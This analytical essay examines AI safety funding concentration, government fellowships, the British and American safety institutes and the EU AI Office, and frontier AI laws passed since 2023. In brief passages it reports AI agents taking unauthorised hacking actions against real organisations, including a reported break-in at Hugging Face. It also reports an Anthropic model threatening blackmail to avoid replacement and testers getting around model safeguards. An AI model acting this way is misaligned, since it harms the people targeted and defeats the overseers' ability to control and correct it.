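A dominant donor can end a group's main source of income with one decision. In October 2023, five months after the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, Open Philanthropy gave it a $1.87 million "exit grant", enough to last about a year, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety exit grant October 2023*. Open Philanthropy had given the centre $5.16 million less than a year earlier. The centre survived the loss of the field's largest donor, and its lobbying arm co-sponsored California's frontier safety bill in 2024. A less famous group might have had more trouble replacing the money.

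The money also depended on the wealth and opinions of one couple, Tuna and Moskovitz, who controlled it. Open Philanthropy could only recommend grants. Its available assets fell by roughly half in 2022, in large part because Meta's share price fell, and had recovered about half of that loss by March 2024. Berger also wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved, and that their views would now affect some decisions that staff had recently made alone.

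When funding is concentrated, a whole field can share one organisation's oversights. In 2025 Berger admitted that Open Philanthropy had been too slow to expand its technical safety grants and that nobody on its staff had clearly been responsible for information security, which includes protecting model weights from theft. If there had been many large funders, another might have noticed the gap. Companies also did worst on weight security among their White House commitments, though they could have paid for it themselves.

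There is less evidence that the money produced uniform opinions. Open Philanthropy supported both researchers who found that language models could help people with little training develop pathogens and RAND, which reported that current models did not increase the risk. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, which are more restrictive than anything in Biden's order. Most of these people still agreed that catastrophic risk deserved attention, the belief critics of the 2023 surge wanted to question.

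The concentration was also useful to opponents. Ted Cruz and the Washington Examiner could cast doubt on RAND, Georgetown researchers and White House advisers all at once by tracing their funding to one source. Berger called the media's scepticism understandable and said he wanted more funders to join. Evidence that these attacks changed a vote or decision is much harder to find.

One patron can also be steadier than a government, because a donor who cares about an issue doesn't need votes to keep paying for it. In May 2025, four months after Trump revoked Biden's order, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation gave RAND another $2.5 million, some of it for policy training and research, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*.

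### When MacArthur left nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security shows what can happen when such a donor stops. MacArthur had supported work on international security since 1984 and, by its own estimate, supplied about 45 per cent of philanthropic money for civil-society groups working on nuclear issues. It gave them $100 million between 2015 and 2020, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*. In early 2021 it announced that it would leave, and it spread a final $30 million over three years.

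MacArthur decided to end its nuclear security programme even though the danger of nuclear war hadn't passed. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that the foundation had planned the programme as a time-limited "big bet" and made the decision after a midpoint review. Outside evaluators had seen no clear path from its current strategy to the results it wanted. A donor who judges grants by their measurable effect may reach the same conclusion about AI policy after a few years of political defeats.

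Toma (2022) expected MacArthur's exit from nuclear security to leave a gap of about $5 million a year, after allowing for new donors such as Longview. MacArthur's programme had spent about $10 million a year, so on that measure new donors would replace roughly half. MacArthur was leaving other fields at about the same time, and grantees told Inside Philanthropy (*After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*) that nuclear security had the most acute problems because it had so few other funders. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* lists research and advocacy centres, university programmes and grassroots-led projects among the work MacArthur had funded.

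MacArthur wasn't the only cause of the decline. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists yearly totals that fell by two thirds, from $83.7 million in 2018 to $27.2 million in 2021, when MacArthur was still making grants. This suggests that several donors were losing interest at once. A Herfindahl index doesn't capture this risk, because it counts ten donors who follow the same fashion as ten independent ones.

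MacArthur's exit hurt the groups more than the laws they had helped bring about. MacArthur had supported some of the work that led to the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle weapons. Congress has paid for that programme. Supporters of frontier AI rules had no comparable federal statute in 2023, so they still needed donors to fund advocacy for one.

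In 2025 AI safety got 72 per cent of its funding from its largest donor, Coefficient Giving, whereas nuclear security had got 45 per cent from its own. AI safety also had much more money. Without Coefficient Giving, the other funders in the table would still have given $154 million, nearly twice what the three main funds gave in 2023, the year Biden signed his order. But many groups that had grown since then would have had to dismiss staff.

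### Did the base grow wider?

Open Philanthropy's defenders can point out that young causes often start with one patron. Berger's favourite example is the American movement to build more housing. His small early grants were enough to make Open Philanthropy its biggest funder, and the movement has since helped win major zoning reforms in New York and California. But it could recruit people who wanted cheaper homes for themselves, and it is harder to build a constituency for preventing a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

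They can also point to the other side's spending. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft together spent more than $60 million on federal lobbying in 2023 on all issues, including AI, which is much more than Open Philanthropy gave to AI safety worldwide. That helps explain why one large donor mattered so much to the safety groups. It doesn't make them less fragile, because a group with rich opponents has more to lose when its donor leaves.

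The growth in giving since 2023 is a better reply, if it came from new people. The same calculation for each year gives these results:

| Year | Largest funder | All funders counted | Largest funder's share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $73 million | $117 million | 62% | 4,700 |
| 2023 | $46 million | $80 million | 57% | 4,700 |
| 2024 | $64 million | $111 million | 57% | 3,600 |
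| 2025 | $400 million | $554 million | 72% | 5,400 |
| 2026 (forecast) | $1 billion | $1.78 billion | 56% | 3,800 |

The yearly lists don't cover the same funders, and only the 2024 list includes grants from a government agency and from AI companies. The table also probably overstates the increase in 2025. Coefficient Giving's technical grants grew 3.4-fold that year, but its total in the table grew sixfold, which suggests that the later figure includes more kinds of work. Still, about three quarters of the growth between 2023 and 2025 came from the organisation that was already the largest. The new funders were small. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* lists five that had started since the beginning of 2023, four of which planned to give a combined $8.5 to $9.7 million that year. Some of that money also came from Tallinn.

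The forecasts for 2026 suggest more of a widening in the base of funders, since Longview and the OpenAI Foundation account for over 40 per cent of the expected increase. The forecasts are rough, and Longview's is just double its giving in the first half of the year. Coefficient Giving warned in March 2026 that its AI grants might not rise dramatically, because its staff may spend their time building new organisations that can absorb more money later. If its grants stayed at $400 million and everyone else met the forecast, its share would fall to 34 per cent and the index to about 2,600.

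New donors don't always bring independent judgement. In 2025, Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed for donors other than Good Ventures, to over $200 million across all causes. That protects its grantees if Tuna and Moskovitz stop giving, but the same staff advise on where the money should go.

Much of the new wealth also comes from the companies that frontier rules would regulate. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Berger expects the AI boom to produce many more donors. A fall in the value of AI companies could shrink several of these fortunes at once, much as the fall in Meta's shares shrank Moskovitz's. The OpenAI Foundation's safety priorities are biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. It could spend $250 million a year on these without funding advocacy for any law that OpenAI opposes.

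## What did 2023 leave inside governments?

Donors also paid for AI specialists to work inside the American government, and most of those specialists stayed in policy afterwards. Governments set up three bodies to deal with frontier AI: safety institutes in Britain and the United States, and the European Commission's AI Office. All three were still operating in 2026, but only the AI Office has a basis in legislation.

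### How fellowships place people

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs the fellowship that drew the most criticism in 2023. It selects fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid test, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Fellows train part-time for about three months, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They then approach the offices they would like to join, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. A fellow can spend up to two years at a federal agency, a congressional office or a think tank. The host directs the work, but Horizon pays the salary, which will be $130,000 a year for a mid-level fellow starting in 2027.

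The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies take on outsiders in this way without the usual hiring process, as Partnership for Public Service's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act Hiring and Placement* explains. eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) requires the host agency to certify that the nonprofit qualifies. It allows assignments of up to two years, with an extension of up to two more, and lets either the agency or the nonprofit end an assignment at any time.

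Congressional offices follow separate rules. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) generally forbids members to let outsiders pay for official work. It makes an exception for fellowships that mainly serve the fellow's education, and tells members not to assign duties that would benefit the sponsor, even indirectly.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training another 35, according to its January 2026 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. TechCongress, an older programme that works only with Congress, gives its record in *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) and its latest intake in *Where They're Serving*.

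| | Horizon | TechCongress |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Agencies, Congress and think tanks | Congress |
| Fellows placed before 2026 | More than 80 since 2022 | 130 since 2015 |
| Fellows in 2026 | 35 | 15 |
| Careers afterwards | Over 90% in full-time policy or government roles | Over two thirds in the public sector, including 35 hired as congressional staff |
| Funding | Started with almost $3 million from Open Philanthropy | No funder provides more than 20% of the budget |

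The two career figures aren't comparable, because a think-tank job counts as policy work but not as public-sector work. The 35 TechCongress fellows who became congressional staff, 27 per cent of all its fellows, are a stricter measure. Congress had to pay their salaries itself once they joined its staff.

Horizon's intake kept growing after governments lost interest in safety. Its 2026 group was well above the average of about 20 fellows a year that it placed from 2022 to 2025. This suggests lasting support from donors and lasting demand from host offices, which get a specialist for free.

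### The Politico investigation

In October 2023, a few weeks before Biden signed his order, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the three senators who hosted the AI forums with Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for advanced models, had one who came directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee and the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

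Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. Fellows could help write rules for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had ties to both. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Other critics worried more about the fellows' ideas than about money. Deborah Raji, a researcher who had attended the first forum, feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards speculative disasters and away from bias and misinformation.

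Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said that Horizon did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. He added in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted to influence specific policies. His answer on screening is hard to reconcile with a document that Open Philanthropy last updated in August 2022, when it was still setting up the fellowship. Open Philanthropy wrote in it that it would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said it valued ideological diversity.

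Probably no one broke the rules. Politico named the 1970 Act as the legal basis for fellows on Capitol Hill, but the regulation lists bodies such as the Library of Congress, not members' offices, so each chamber's ethics rules matter more. Those rules concern benefits to the sponsor, Horizon, which took no position on licensing. Open Philanthropy did care about the outcome, but it funded Horizon and was not itself the sponsor.

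An earlier investigation, POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, found that fellowship programmes didn't have to disclose where their own money came from. About 14 per cent of the reports that Senate fellows filed between 2016 and 2018 left out the source of their income, and the House collected no such reports. POGO also places fellows in Congress and voluntarily publishes their stipends.

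*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) went further than Politico by calling the influence covert. That is too strong, since Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

### What the placement figures leave out

A list of placements doesn't show what fellows changed. Young's office told Politico that its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly worked on a semiconductor law. The Washington Examiner later counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It noted that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted one, introduced a bill in 2025 to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not respond when asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Some fellows have published essays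 against apocalyptic predictions about AI.

The fellows seem to have had limited influence on the Senate, since the forum hosts' roadmap contained no testing requirement and Blumenthal's licensing outline never became a bill.

The career figures have a different weakness, because people who apply to spend a year in Washington are already interested in policy and many might have found a job there anyway. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment for donors, said it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. A better test would check how many of the applicants Horizon narrowly rejected were working in government a few years later.

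Zwetsloot himself told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships were no long-term solution, because the government needs permanent experts of its own. That change is happening slowly. Rounds's office, for example, had a fellow from Horizon in 2023 and one from TechCongress working on AI in 2026.

### Three public bodies

The safety institutes and the AI Office pay their own staff, so they don't depend on donors. But they differ greatly in how much legal protection they have.

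| | British institute | American institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding act | Government decision, November 2023 | Commerce Department decision, November 2023 | European Commission decision, January 2024 |
| Budget | £66 million a year | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2024 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Smaller than Britain's | More than 140 planned |
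| Statute | None | None of its own | The AI Act |
| Name since 2025 | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Unchanged |

### Britain after the renaming

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that "Security" better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

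In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa considers the renaming a real change of policy. She writes that the British and American bodies now deal only with security risks, meaning threats from malicious outsiders. She also found that the British institute had removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability" from its public materials.

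She is right about bias and fairness, but the institute did not stop working on the dangers that had dominated Bletchley. The AI Security Institute still lists research on problems that can arise without a malicious outsider, including whether AI systems behave as intended (alignment), how to control those that don't, and whether AI can copy itself or manipulate people.

The AI Security Institute's work in 2026 is better evidence than its list of topics. It published about 40 updates between January and late October, compared with 23 in all of 2024. They include evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September the institute reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than its predecessors. The institute expanded a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in 2026 it agreed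 to work with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Its technical team had grown from just over 30 researchers in May 2024 to more than 100 people.

Part of the increase in updates reflects a new openness. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025 but had mostly shared the results with governments and companies. But the institute also tripled its technical staff, which it is unlikely to have done only to keep up appearances.

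The institute has also given its critics something to cite against it. By the end of September 2026, it had disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It then tightened the security of its tests.

### Access without power

Britain's institute can test a model but can't stop a company from releasing it. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a June 2026 House of Lords debate in which a member said the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch. The member said Anthropic had released them anyway, and wanted the institute to have a legal power to delay such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both models.

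Before the renaming, Labour ministers told the UK Parliament that they would place binding requirements on the companies building the most powerful systems and strengthen the institute's role. But in July 2025, when a member asked about statutory powers for the institute, the minister Feryal Clark said existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). In April 2026, another minister described the institute's job as building an evidence base, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September 2026, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was still asking the government whether voluntary commitments were enough.

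Members of Parliament have had some trouble meeting the institute. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting request from July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. A founding statute could require the institute to report to Parliament regularly.

### The American institute under Trump

Vice President Harris announced the American institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. The Commerce Department set it up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The order had given the department much of its AI work but had not created the institute, so Trump's revocation of the order did not abolish it.

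In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that national security had become a cover for censorship and regulation. Rachovitsa reports that NIST had already told its outside scientific partners to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. But in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration assigned the centre to evaluate American and foreign frontier models for national security risks.

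Joint testing with Britain survived the change of government, though its focus may have shifted. In late 2024 the two institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its hacking abilities trailed those of the leading closed American models. That finding suited an administration more interested in competition than in safety, but one assessment is too little to prove a general shift, particularly as the centre doesn't publish all its work.

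It still had no statute of its own by late 2026, because the bill that would have provided one failed in 2024 and its successor was still pending in Congress.

### The AI Office

Negotiators added the AI Office to the EU's AI Act in 2023 as they agreed on rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had not included it, so the Office is partly a product of the 2023 surge. The Commission set it up within its own administration in January 2024. The Act came into force that August and gave the Office a legal role, including enforcing the rules for general-purpose models.

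That makes the Office the hardest of the three to abolish. The Commission could cut the Office's staff or move them to its other work, promoting European AI companies. But removing the Office's role in the Act would take an amendment, which needs the same broad agreement as a repeal. The Office hasn't yet faced a hostile leader, because Ursula von der Leyen has led the Commission since the Office was created.

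### The scientific report and the network

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as chair. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, had representatives on its advisory panel, according to Rachovitsa. A second edition followed in February 2026. Britain's technology department provided operational support for the first edition, so the report is not fully independent of the British government.

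The institutes formed an international network in 2024. By the time Rachovitsa wrote, Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India all had institutes. The other members rejected an American and British proposal to rename the network, and the United States stayed out of its second and third joint tests. But by February 2026 the members were meeting under a name that omitted "safety", the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They met again in Seoul that July. Australia had meanwhile founded an institute with "Safety" in its name.

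### Who could close them?

A British technology secretary could close the AI Security Institute without a vote in Parliament, and an American commerce secretary could do much the same to the centre in Washington. But British ministers now have good reasons to keep their institute. It is their main source of independent information about unreleased models, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. Nobody knows how much those reasons would matter to a government that wanted to close it.

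The American case is better evidence of durability, because an unsympathetic administration could have abolished the institute but chose to change its purpose instead. However, a later secretary could change that purpose again just as easily.

Both institutes also depend on the companies' goodwill, because they test unreleased models under voluntary agreements. If Anthropic or OpenAI stopped sharing new models before release, neither institute could compel them to resume. Either institute could therefore lose much of its usefulness while keeping its budget and staff.

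## Do the binding rules passed since 2023 show lasting support?

The European Union, South Korea, California, New York and Illinois now have binding rules for developers of frontier models. Legislators gave all five laws final approval after 2023, so some support for regulation outlasted the surge. But California and New York dropped the toughest provisions they had considered, and the state laws mostly require companies to publish safety plans and follow them.

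### What the rules require

| Law | Models covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty | In force | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | Over 10^25 operations for the full duties | Test models, reduce systemic risks, secure models, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, Commission's powers from August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
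| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations; full duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Same, but incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | January 2027 | Attorney general and a new state office |
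| Illinois's SB 315 | Same as California | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeat violations | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Attorney general |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Over 10^26 operations | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT |

The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses a "systemic risk", and in July 2025 it published a code of practice explaining what providers of such models should do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the Act's binding duties. Signatories sort models into risk tiers by capability, with at least one tier that no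 current model has reached, and report the worst disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The three state laws share most of their text. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the same thresholds for a catastrophic risk as the federal FRONTIER bill: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same definition.

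The penalties differ enormously. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California. South Korea's maximum is about $20,000, and its government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

Lawyers disagree about when some of the duties Illinois imposes begin. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, dates most of them to January 2027, while the table in the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) shows incident reports and transparency reports starting a year later. Both sources have the audits starting in 2028.

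California passed two more bills in September 2026, but neither requires developers to have their models checked. According to Kalkar and colleagues, SB 813 lets the state certify organisations that verify AI systems, without requiring any developer to hire one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Together, the bills may create a supply of qualified auditors that a later law could require developers to hire.

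China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023 that require some providers to pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues note that the rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, so they are weak evidence of support for preventing a catastrophe.

### How SB 1047 became SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Exactly a year later, he signed Wiener's replacement, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes both bills, which differ greatly.

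| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the model posed an unreasonable risk | No limit on release |
| Emergency shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut down the whole system | Not required |
| Outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Updating the rules | A new state board could change which models were covered | A state department makes recommendations to legislators |
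| Computing clusters | Operators had to check whether customers meant to train a covered model | No duties |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million |

In his veto message, Newsom complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Yet he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and reserves its main duties for the richest developers. His stated objection therefore can't be the whole reason for the veto. SB 53's lighter duties better explain why he signed it.

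Newsom also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He sought advice from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended openness about risks, incident reporting and independent evaluation, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow much of the report.

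Legislators then weakened SB 53 further to reduce opposition. They removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. An early version had passed the state Senate 37 to 0. Despite the concessions, the final version passed 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

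In one of those late changes, legislators narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those in which somebody is hurt. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the agents had used deception to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law may therefore not require a company to report one of the clearest examples so far of the loss of control it was written to address.

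### New York and Illinois

New York's law went through a similar process. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, sponsored by Andrew Gounardes in the Senate and Alex Bores in the Assembly. That version would have barred developers from releasing a model they judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that pressure from the technology industry led to later changes.

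Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to amend it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with California's. They also removed the release ban. Maximum penalties fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The old figures happen to match what SB 1047 would have charged the developer of the cheapest model it covered, which was 10 and 30 per cent of $100 million.

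New York kept some provisions that are stronger than California's. The final Act creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, an experienced regulator of banks and insurers, and makes the largest developers pay its running costs. The office can write its own rules, a power that California's emergency agency mostly lacks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its assured income, permanent staff and basis in statute make it more secure than the federal institute in Washington.

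Illinois then brought back the audits that California had dropped. Its law requires the largest developers to hire independent auditors every year and send the full reports to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to CBS News' *Pritzker to sign Illinois bill aimed at artificial intelligence accountability*. Democrats held 78 seats in the House and 40 in the Senate, so at least 32 Republican representatives and 12 Republican senators voted for it.

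State laws became stronger from 2025 to 2026, which suggests that support had not steadily declined since 2023. New York required faster incident reports and Illinois required audits, though neither state restored the limit on release.

### Pledges that became duties

Much of what these laws require was already in the companies' voluntary commitments. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks but that some reported too little. New York's legislators adopted nearly the same finding. The New York bill's sponsor argued in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) that a legal duty would remove any company's incentive to cut corners on its promises.

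| What companies promised in 2023 and 2024 | What California requires of the largest developers |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework with danger thresholds | Publish one and follow it |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Describe how they protect them |
| Have outsiders test models | Describe how they use outside evaluators |
| Report what models can and can't do | Summarise risk assessments when releasing a model |
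| Explain changes to their approach | Publish major changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Hold back models that remain too dangerous | Nothing |

The most valuable change is that a company can now be fined for breaking its own framework or making a misleading statement about it.

But under SB 53, the company still writes its own framework. A promise to stop training a dangerous model is enforceable only if the company includes it, and the company can later remove it if it publishes its reasons. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and the law does not forbid such a change. A company can also limit what is enforceable by promising very little. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill set no specific standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they dealt with catastrophic risk.

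### What Europe's chapter owes to 2023

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 regulated AI by its use, with strict rules for high-risk purposes such as screening job applicants, and set no duties for general-purpose models. France proposed such duties in spring 2022, while chairing the member states' negotiations. The member states adopted a version of them on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which is too soon for ChatGPT to have prompted the decision.

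That version treated a general-purpose model as a possible component of a high-risk product and left the detailed duties for the Commission to decide later. The idea that the most powerful models might be dangerous in themselves entered the text during 2023. In June, the European Parliament added duties for the developers of all foundation models. In December, negotiators created the upper tier for systemic risk, with its compute threshold, less than six weeks after Biden used a compute threshold in his executive order.

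France, Germany and Italy resisted the binding duties at a late stage but failed to remove them. They had wanted codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first, and the final Act lets companies use a code to show that they comply. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

The surge therefore did not produce the AI Act as a whole, but it probably did produce the Act's frontier tier. Without the surge, the EU would most likely still have regulated general-purpose models in some way, since the member states had already agreed to do so. It is much less likely that the law would have mentioned systemic risk or singled out the models trained with the most computation.

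### What the state laws owe to 2023

The threshold of 10^26 operations, which Alstott proposed and Biden's order adopted, is the easiest link to follow between that order and the American laws. Wiener copied the threshold into SB 1047 before Trump revoked the order, and it is now in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which a president cannot revoke.

Some of the people are the same too. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047 with Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice. Those two groups also sponsored SB 53, with the Secure AI Project replacing the centre's lobbying arm. Labour and civil-society groups supported SB 53 as well, so by 2025 the coalition was broader than the one that had advised Biden.

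The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 cites the extinction statement, a textbook by the Center for AI Safety's director, the EU's AI Act, and above all the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit. Gounardes cited the same report in New York, and Newsom's veto message pointed to the US AI Safety Institute as a source of evidence. These citations are good evidence that the institutions of 2023 supplied arguments to the states, but weaker evidence that legislators would have voted differently without them.

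### Later events and other worries

There is considerable evidence for the rival account that state legislators were responding to events after 2023. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) quotes Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, on a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and an attack on a water utility in which AI was used. He also mentioned Mythos, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for a public release. Governor JB Pritzker mainly argued that Congress had refused to act. Even the committee in California devoted several paragraphs to recent experiments, including one from 2025 in which an Anthropic model threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

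Most state AI laws address subjects other than frontier safety. Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 159 state AI laws enacted in 2025, of which only California's and New York's were comprehensive frontier laws. By 1 July 2026 states had enacted another 109, including 14 on companion chatbots. None of the 109 was a comprehensive frontier law, because Pritzker did not sign Illinois's until the following week. Connecticut adopted only one part of such a law, protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

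But the events don't match the laws very well. A shooting or an attack on a single water utility would fall outside Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk unless it hurt more than 50 people or caused over $1 billion in damage. Legislators starting from those events would be unlikely to write a law about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but they already had a text, and the events gave them a reason to pass it.

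The rival account is therefore mostly compatible with the one that credits 2023. The people who started the surge supplied the definitions and the threshold, but many of the votes came because of later events. The surge was too shallow to carry these laws on its own, since SB 1047 failed in 2024, when most of its support came from people already worried about catastrophe. It looks more durable in that it left behind work that later legislators could use.

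### Trump's order against state laws

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, five months after the Senate voted down a ban on them. The order created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge laws that were not "minimally burdensome", and told the Commerce Department to explore withholding federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. It listed some subjects that the federal government should leave to the states, including child safety and data centres, the issues with the largest organised movements behind them. The order did not give frontier safety the same protection, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought in April 2026 that New York's and California's frontier safety laws could be prime targets.

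An executive order can't repeal a state law. Zhang and colleagues point out that the federal government generally needs an act of Congress to override one. Without such an act, the task force would have to persuade a court to block the law, for instance by arguing that the state was regulating commerce outside its borders.

Three states could also repeal their own laws. Besides each state's governor, repeal would take 41 lower-house members and 21 senators in California, 76 and 32 in New York, and 60 and 30 in Illinois, for a total of 263 people including the governors. A federal statute, which takes 279 people to enact, could override all three laws at once.

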